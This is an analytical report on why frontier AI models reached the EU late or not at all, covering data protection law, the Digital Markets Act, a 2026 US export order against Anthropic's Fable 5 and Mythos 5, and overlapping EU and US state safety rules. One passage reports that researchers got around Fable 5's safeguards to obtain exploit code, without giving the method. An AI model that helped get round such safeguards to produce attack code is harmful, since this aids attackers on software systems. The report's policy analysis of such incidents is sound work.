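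Companies have deleted models for reasons unrelated to frontier safety. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed, in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. Federal copyright law also allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this basis when it sued the company in 2023. American courts may therefore be more likely to remove a leading model from the market because of its training data than because it is dangerous.

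## How often frontier models have reached Europe late or not at all

Companies have sometimes chosen to launch models in the EU late or not at all, even without a request from the Commission. They have done so with roughly one release in nine since 2018, apparently most often because of data protection law. Such delays had become rare by 2026, and there is little sign so far that the AI Act has made them more common again.

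### Counting 375 releases

The most thorough count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. GovAI's researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and checked whether each reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never. For each delay or non-release, they used public sources to judge the most likely main cause.

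| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of its time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The researchers judged regulation the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, or 82%. In nine others they pointed to reasons such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, and they found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release.

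The 68 cases probably cover fewer than 68 models, because the researchers seem to have counted a release twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68.

The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to find the highest-ranked model at each date. When that model became available may be the most useful comparison for anyone worried about Europe falling behind, because a missing minor model matters little if a better one is available. The UK never had to wait for the highest-ranked model, and the EU waited once, for one way of using it.

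GovAI also found that delays became less common over time, and it offers two explanations. The companies turned from research groups into businesses, with lawyers to handle compliance and a stronger interest in selling everywhere, and regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. The first change would have reduced delays even if regulators had done nothing, and it is unclear from the overall trend which change mattered more.

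### How data protection law holds up a launch

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already public. Text from the web contains a lot of this information, including in CVs, court reports and old forum posts. A developer needs a legal basis to train on it.

Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. They must show that they have a genuine interest in using the data, that they need it, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest. Companies and regulators can easily disagree about the last step. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developers could use this basis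 for AI models, but left the outcome to be decided case by case.

The board also warned that unlawful training can make a model's later use unlawful, unless the model is truly anonymous. Doubt about how a company gathered its data can therefore make it unclear whether the company can launch the model.

The GDPR also gives people the right to ask a company to correct or erase information about them. This is hard to do with a language model, which doesn't store facts in separate records that an engineer can look up and delete. The company may have to filter the model's answers instead and persuade the regulator that this is enough.

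Before starting high-risk processing, a company must write an impact assessment. If a high risk remains and the company can't reduce it, it must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to respond and can take six more. The AI Act has no such waiting period before a launch. Companies usually try to avoid the consultation by reducing the risk first, but informal talks with a regulator can take just as long.

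Google's first chatbot, Bard, is an early example. Google opened it to American and British users on 21 March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU that June. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google for the whole EU, objected that it hadn't received an impact assessment. Google postponed the launch and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July, almost four months after the UK.

Regulators can also ban a company from processing data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while the AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3%. Companies had reason to take the threat seriously after Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes.

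Companies have another reason to hold a product back from the EU, because the GDPR can apply to data processing in the United States if it relates to a service offered to people in the EU. A company without an EU office can make the GDPR less likely to apply by not offering the service there.

### Why images, audio and video fare worse

GovAI found that models handling images, audio or live video seem to face greater barriers than text models. One likely reason is that personal data is harder to remove from these media than from text. Software can find and delete most names, email addresses and phone numbers in text. Developers can blur faces in photographs, but a model trained only on blurred faces will be poor at describing people.

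Photographs can also disclose information about health, religion and ethnic origin, which the GDPR gives extra protection. A picture of a hospital ward or a wedding might do so. An ordinary photo doesn't automatically count as biometric data, which requires technical processing that can identify a person, but the question is more likely to arise when a model can recognise faces.

Using the model adds another problem. If someone points a phone camera at a café and asks an AI about the room, the company receives pictures of customers who never agreed to that. A person can also type gossip about a friend into a chatbot, but a camera picks up whoever is in view.

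Some AI products have reached the EU late. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, a year and a half after its US launch, and at first offered only text chat. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU and the UK at the end of February 2025. Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for delays to Sora, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and other products, but these products faced different legal problems. Sora was also delayed in the UK, where the AI Act doesn't apply, and the law didn't change in either place before it opened there.

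### The UK as a test

Delays were more common in the EU than in the UK, even though the UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. The wording of the law therefore probably doesn't explain the delays by itself. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to training and using language models.

Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts supports this explanation. In June 2024 the company paused the plan in both the EU and the UK after regulators raised concerns. It announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead in the UK. It didn't begin in the EU until May 2025, about eight months later, although the company, the posts and most of the legal text were the same.

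Disputes with no close British equivalent took up part of that time. In spring 2025 a German consumer association, supported by the privacy group noyb, warned Meta about its training plans, as Slaughter and May reported. A court in Cologne then refused to stop the training. Irish officials had meanwhile opened an inquiry into how X used Europeans' posts to train its Grok models. A company operating in the EU may satisfy its main regulator and still face a challenge in another member state.

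The UK figures also help to separate the effects of data protection law from those of other EU laws. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms, applies in the UK, but about 26 releases were late or missing there, compared with about 41 in the EU. If all 26 were also late or missing in the EU, only about 15 releases were affected in the EU but not in the UK.

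The test is imperfect because companies often treat Europe as a single region. OpenAI has withheld features from the EU, the UK and Switzerland together, so a question about EU law may delay access for British users too. Language may also matter, since a British launch needs only English, though GovAI counted language problems among the non-regulatory causes. Data protection is still the best explanation for most of the delays, particularly as the AI Act's duties for models didn't exist for most of the eight years.

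### Claude 3 Opus, 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. European developers could use it through the API on the same day as Americans, but the Claude web app didn't open in the EU until 14 May. British users had been able to use the app since July 2023.

Anthropic had never offered its app in the EU, so the wait began long before Opus, which happened to be the leading model during the last part of it. In March, a software company in Paris could build a product on Opus even though people there couldn't subscribe to Claude.

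That split is consistent with data protection as the cause. A business that uses the API normally decides what personal data to send and why, and carries much of the legal responsibility. In its own app, Anthropic has that responsibility towards every user. But a young company could also have launched in this order because it hadn't yet set up customer support or payments for a new market. The AI Act's model duties began in August 2025, too late to be a direct cause.

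### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, "but not in the EU". It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement that CoinGeek reprints. Meta still planned to offer Europeans a text-only model and to release the multimodal one in the UK. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta didn't explain exactly what its concern was.

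CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, attributes the decision to the AI Act, but Meta's statement doesn't mention the Act. According to the same article, Meta complained specifically about restrictions on training with public Facebook and Instagram posts, which was a data protection dispute. Meta had paused that training a month earlier.

Meta carried out its plan in September 2024, when it released Llama 3.2 under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. CoinGeek had expected the ban to stop businesses elsewhere from serving EU customers with the models, but the licences exempted people who only use a finished product.

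These facts show that Meta withheld the models and treated the UK differently, but not that any law required this. By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all offering Europeans models that could interpret images, so EU law did not forbid such models in general. Meta may have faced a greater risk because it had so many personal photographs and because it couldn't change or recall weights once people had downloaded them. It was also arguing with European regulators, and withholding a popular free model put pressure on them. Meta may have acted for both reasons, and its one-sentence explanation doesn't reveal how much each mattered.

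### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act. The law requires Apple to let competitors' products work with certain functions of its devices. Apple argued that this could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as a sign that the features would restrict competition.

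Apple launched the features in the United States on 28 October 2024 and on iPhones and iPads in the EU on 31 March 2025, five months later. But Mac owners in the EU could use them from October if they set their language to American English. The Digital Markets Act's strictest duties covered the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, whereas the GDPR covered all three. This difference is unusually good evidence that the Digital Markets Act influenced Apple's decision to delay the features on iPhones and iPads.

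The delay doesn't prove Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act left it no safe way to launch Apple Intelligence in the EU, since that law was still in force when the features arrived there in March. GovAI's figures don't cover this case, because Apple isn't one of the four companies studied and Apple Intelligence is a set of product features rather than a frontier model.

Competition law can also make AI more available. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses, and Italy's competition authority and the Commission challenged the ban. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) on 13 July, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI gave no reason, but the regulators' pressure on Meta probably helped.

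### How far to trust the figures

GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative, and describes regulation as the primary cause, though not necessarily the only one. Companies rarely explain a late launch in detail. Those that do may blame regulation to help them lobby for looser rules, or to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that a product wasn't ready. Others may keep quiet about a real legal worry to avoid attracting a regulator's attention.

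The main finding is fairly robust, since regulation would still be the main cause of at least half the delays even if the researchers were wrong about 22 of the 56 cases. The narrower claim about data protection is less certain because it depends on identifying one law from public statements as vague as Meta's.

A larger problem is that the headline rate counts all releases equally. Suppose one company launches ten models, bringing nine to Europe on time and one 300 days late. Another launches ten and brings five of them two days late. The first has a delay rate of 10% and the second 50%, although Europeans lost 300 days of access to a model in the first case and ten in the second. The 11% rate could mean a serious loss or a minor nuisance, depending on how long the delays were and how good the alternatives were. The comparison with the highest-ranked model suggests that the loss was usually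 small.

The EU's rate also depends on which companies are counted. Including the French developer Mistral would probably have lowered it, since Europe is Mistral's home market. Including DeepSeek might have raised it, because Italy's data protection regulator ordered a block on its chatbot in January 2025. The count also tracks models, not individual features, so a model that arrived on time without its voice or video features could look fully available.

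News coverage sometimes went further than GovAI's study. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute writes that EU rules are "stalling AI adoption" and describes 11% of advanced releases as "delayed or blocked". GovAI measured release dates, not how many people or businesses adopted AI, and in most cases the company decided to wait. Markeviciute is right that companies also cite the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act for late launches, but a company's explanation is weaker evidence than proof that the law caused the delay.

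John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told her that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. That seems reasonable, provided they also consider what people gain from the wait. When Bard eventually launched in the EU, for example, Google gave its users more control over their data, a benefit that GovAI's delay rate doesn't measure.

The study's dates are its main limit for judging the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Their finding that the Act didn't cause most past delays doesn't show what companies will do now that they risk a fine. EU legislators were also still changing other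 rules in the summer of 2026. Markeviciute notes that one proposal would make data protection law more workable for AI developers, while a review of copyright law could make launches harder.

### Releases since August 2026

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 models in the first months after enforcement began. The table shows what was announced about access.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
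| 13 August | Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's activity on a Mac | Not available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland; opened there to Pro subscribers on 20 August |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations first, then all paid plans within days |
| 7 October | GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat | Paid plans worldwide that day, free and Go plans from the next day |

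The first big test was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that it went first to business users in Daybreak, a programme that 9to5Mac describes as focused on cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release had taken longer than hoped, and OpenAI said Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. That caution affected Americans as well as Europeans, so it wouldn't count as a European delay under GovAI's method.

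OpenAI announced no regional exclusion for Astra. In its launch post, on its Latvian site as in English, it promised access to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days. Access did vary by subscription. According to Notebookcheck, subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan got 50 Astra messages a week in the ordinary chat window, while Plus subscribers could use it only in OpenAI's work and coding tools.

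In October, News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) described the wider release as global, and OpenAI's Swedish site does the same. A global announcement makes a Europe-specific delay of weeks or months unlikely, though some Europeans may not have had access on the first day, because OpenAI releases models gradually.

Features were released less evenly. Europeans waited a week for Computer History, which records what people do in their apps and on websites, and then only Pro subscribers got it. American businesses had been able to use it from the start. Data protection is an obvious possible reason for the wait, but OpenAI didn't give one. In July OpenAI had also launched public publishing for ChatGPT Sites, its website builder, but not in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. Other features, such as connected health records and bank accounts,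 were available only in the United States. Canadians and Australians couldn't use them either, so EU law alone doesn't explain those limits.

### Where the model runs

Some European businesses need a model that they are allowed to use and that also runs on servers inside the EU. Microsoft sells access to models on its Azure cloud under several arrangements, including "global" deployments, which may process a question in any Azure region that hosts the model, and "data zone" deployments, which keep processing within either the United States or the EU. The GDPR allows transfers of personal data to the United States under certain conditions, but many hospitals, banks and public bodies prefer to avoid such transfers.

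When Astra launched on 3 September, Microsoft listed a global deployment and an American data zone but no European one. A German bank that required its data to be processed in its own region therefore could not use Astra through Azure that week, although an American bank with the same policy could. Microsoft had offered the earlier GPT-5.6 with data zones "from day one".

Smaller models had been delayed in Europe before. In March, Microsoft announced that the launch of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano would include Europe. By April the models were available in the American data zone, and a customer asked on Microsoft's website when they would reach the European one (Bagatka, 2026).

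The gap for OpenAI's best models has since closed. *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, a page by EUrouter, which sells access to AI models, now lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with processing confined to the EU. A shortage of suitable servers in Europe may have been the only cause of the earlier delay.

European customers who wanted Claude through Azure had a similar difficulty in July. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft offered it through a Swedish address, but as a global deployment, so the model might run in the United States. Anthropic also operated the service itself, which one engineer expected to make approval harder at German companies. Claude was therefore available to Europeans through Azure, but a company's data protection officer could still refuse to approve it.

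OpenAI's launches are an encouraging sign for Europeans, but OpenAI has signed the whole Code of Practice and already had one of the better records on delays. Its launches don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Meta's newest models reached the EU on the same day as the United States and with the same features. Meta would be the most informative case, because it had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's count and has refused to sign the Code. It has published an EU training summary, which suggests that it is again offering at least some of its models there.

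## US federal controls that cut off access from Europe

In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Anthropic's newest public model for almost three weeks because of a US government order. GovAI's count of delayed releases ends in May, so it excludes this episode. Later in June, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic had itself chosen to restrict another model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

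### Who could use Mythos and Fable

Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

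The first users were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, although the UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reported that Anthropic gave access to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries in early June.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The table shows how access to each version changed.

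| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A few Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Approved US organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with others added later | General public |
| By 10 September | Also ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | General public |

### The order of 12 June

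The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed online. Some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

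Americans lost access to the models only because the developer could not verify users' nationality. A developer that could do so would have cut off Europeans and kept its American customers. With better identity checks, a future order of this kind could affect Europeans much more than Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

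Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government never published its evidence. But if the tests are right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could have used a cheaper model that was still online. A worldwide shutdown looks hard to justify on the public evidence.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

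Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for testing them. The department kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### A disputed use of export law

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

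The controls rest on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have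 that power.

The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, so it is a poor fit for a worldwide ban. The best argument for a worldwide ban is that a foreign intelligence service can open an account almost anywhere, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's concern a factual basis. But neither point explains why a vetted bank in Frankfurt had to lose access too.

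Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a US court to cancel the order. The department lifted the controls within weeks, so the court may have little reason to decide whether they were lawful.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 without an export order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release the model to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Only a handful of American companies and organisations got this early access, so businesses in Europe had to wait, as did most in the United States.

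OpenAI had not planned any restriction but paused the release at the White House's request, according to a Politico report relayed by PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models, so OpenAI had reason to comply even though it could presumably have refused. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default. GPT-5.6 later became available in Europe.

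The government was meanwhile working on a more regular procedure. In an executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the release of models with advanced hacking abilities. It was to work as follows:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
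2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could release the model to partners on 31 March and to everyone else in May. The executive order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public release. It mentions American agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities as possible users of these models, but not allied governments.

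The agencies had not finished the framework when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. European governments therefore can't consult the rules to find out how long their companies might wait for the next model.

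### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration's position rests on section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. In a separate analysis, Just Security adds that the president couldn't lawfully have created a permit system without statutory authority.

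Critics on the left and right think the framework is not being applied as written. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

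Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves federal agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to impose a licence requirement. A developer that refused to join the voluntary framework would therefore not violate the order, but it could still receive an export letter.

The critics are right about that pressure, but the procedure was less formal than licensing. A licensing system normally has published criteria, an application and a deadline. In June, developers had none of these and faced something closer to a discretionary veto. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

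### What European authorities asked for and received

The European Commission began asking for access to Mythos well before the export order. In May, while the Commission was pressing Anthropic, OpenAI was offering it a model that could find and exploit software flaws, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

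The EU first had to set up a secure way to use Mythos. It also had to agree with Anthropic on how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, heise online reported, citing the Financial Times. The two sides were still negotiating when the export order arrived.

The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to a Reuters report relayed by VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. On 1 July, the day Fable returned, the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access" and promised to intensify the talks (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). Two weeks later, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American models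 (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

After the controls were lifted, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, leaving Europeans without access. It said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other American and international partners, so the developer was no longer deciding alone who got trusted access.

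ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from June, when Anthropic released the model to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which would mean they started around the unveiling of Mythos in April.

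ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it didn't receive Mythos 5.1, then the latest version. The British institute didn't receive 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, including NATO. The Commission's announcement concerned only ENISA and didn't promise access to national agencies such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI.

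Some European companies may have benefited indirectly. Since 21 August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security, which scans their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't query the model directly. Anthropic announced no regional limit on this service.

The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access through Anthropic's verification programmes. The page neither excludes European applicants nor lists the countries whose organisations qualify. An official European route is not ready yet. The Commission and ENISA are drafting a plan for access to advanced models, and a secure testing platform is due by the end of 2026.

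### Whether the AI Act played a part

The US government ordered Fable's shutdown and requested the first release of GPT-5.6. The cause is less clear for Mythos, because the Code of Practice counts staged release as a safeguard, so a lawyer could present Project Glasswing as a way of complying with the AI Act.

That doesn't show the Act caused the restriction. Anthropic gave security reasons and kept Mythos from most Americans too. The Commission also had no power to enforce the Act's duties for models until August, four months after the restriction began.

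Withholding Mythos 5 from Europeans would also have saved Anthropic little legal work. The Commission would treat Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a single model, so Anthropic had to assess the systemic risks anyway once it offered Fable 5 in the EU.

The EU's own preparations seem to have contributed to ENISA's wait, since the agency needed a secure system before it could use the model. That is a practical requirement for handling a powerful hacking tool and has little to do with the AI Act's duties for developers. It is hard to tell from the public statements how much of the summer's delay came from this work and how much came from the export order and its aftermath.

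### Washington, Brussels and the states compared

The table compares the June export order with the measures available to the Commission and the states.

| | Federal export order | Commission measure under Article 93 | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a model | Licence required for access by foreigners | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU | None |
| Speed | Immediate | Normally at least ten working days for the company to respond | – |
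| Legal basis | Export control law, in a novel and disputed use | An express provision of the AI Act | – |
| Openness | Private letter without specific reasons | Exact reasons to the company | – |
| Appeal | Lawsuit on limited grounds | EU courts | – |

The federal government's clearest advantage is that it can act quickly. If Fable had given criminals a new way to attack hospitals, a two-week consultation could have been disastrous. The Commission can act faster than that in urgent cases, but its power to issue emergency orders is legally uncertain.

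The same speed makes mistakes more damaging. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the problem when it switched the models off. A company also has fewer ways to contest an export order than an ordinary federal decision, because Congress exempted export controls from the general statute that lets courts review agency decisions. The company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did, or violated the Constitution.

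A Commission measure applies only to the EU market, while an American order can remove a model from every country at once. The Commission could not have kept Fable online in June, because the AI Act lets it ask a company to stop supplying a model but does not let it force a company to supply one.

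## Complying with both sets of law, and the federal effort to override the states

A developer that sells a frontier model in both Europe and the United States can use most of its safety work to comply with both the AI Act and the state laws, but it still needs some separate documents. The American rules may soon change. The Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, and the leading bill in Congress would replace much of the three state frontier laws with a federal one.

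### One programme for both

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the Code of Practice's safety chapter, a proposal by Anthropic, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. It found four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce them.

The rules overlap less on publication than this suggests, because the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary. For the other three elements, a company can build one programme that follows the stricter rule on each point.

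| Part of the programme | Stricter rule | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Code | Include harmful manipulation, and cyberattacks that people direct |
| Testing | Code | Bring out the model's full abilities and normally use outside evaluators |
| Decision to release | Code | Hold the model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Public framework | State laws | Publish the text and describe what it redacted |
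| Internal use | State laws | Send regular summaries of catastrophic risk to the state |
| Audit of compliance | Illinois, from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year |
| Records | EU | Keep documentation for ten years, instead of five in California |

Incident reporting is harder to combine because the deadlines depend on the type of incident. From January 2027, a company could set itself a two-day deadline for reporting any serious incident. That would meet the Code's shortest deadline and the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, and only an immediate danger to someone's life would need a faster procedure. The company would report some incidents earlier than the law requires, but its staff wouldn't have to work out under time pressure which definition applied.

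The framework itself is more awkward, because California can enforce whatever promises a company publishes. The company could write a detailed framework for the EU and a vaguer one for California, but if either regulator compared them, the company would have to explain why it promised one government more than the other.

METR's draft framework shows that one document could serve both laws. CSIS doesn't name a company that has adopted such a document, but it cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' existing frameworks already matched much of the Code. For training data, OpenAI instead wrote separate summaries for the EU and California.

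### When another government's rules count

California's SB 53 lets developers follow certain federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated rule, and does so, meets California's reporting requirements even if the federal rule doesn't require it to tell the state anything. If such a developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks SB 53.

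The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law. It also allows only federal rules to be designated, so the office can't designate the EU Code, however strict it is. A company that reports a stolen model to the EU's AI Office may therefore have to report the same theft to California.

Following the Code can still help a large developer in California, because SB 53 requires it to explain how its framework incorporates international standards. Meta could also send its California framework to the AI Office as partial evidence that it complies with the Act by "adequate means". The framework probably would not be enough on its own, since one written for California does not have to cover the risk of harmful manipulation.

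The definitions could become more similar over time. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California's Department of Technology has to consider federal and international usage when it recommends changes to the law's main definitions.

### A national standard

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois may end up setting policy for the whole country. It describes their laws as an apparently coordinated set, with Illinois adding audits to the disclosure and reporting rules of the other two. It predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, much as global companies did with the GDPR.

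The argument is almost certainly right about published documents. People in Texas can read a safety framework on a company's website as easily as people in California, and a company has no reason to test a model for Californians only. States can also influence developers based elsewhere, because no large company will give up customers in New York or Illinois to avoid a disclosure statement.

Only California's law applies so far, so nobody has yet seen how companies will respond to the Illinois audit requirement. Some companies adopted the GDPR's rules worldwide, but AI developers have repeatedly responded to it by launching later in Europe or leaving out features there, which makes it a poor example of one rule for the whole world.

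### A worldwide standard

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can become global practice. Companies that want to sell in Europe adapt their products to EU law and often find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. If this happened with the AI Act, Americans would get much of the Code's protection without an American law.

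CSIS doubts that the effect explains the similarity between the EU and state rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a computation threshold before the EU settled its own rules for models, and most of the state bills still use the order's figure. Many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report Governor Newsom commissioned. Largely the same companies also advised the governments.

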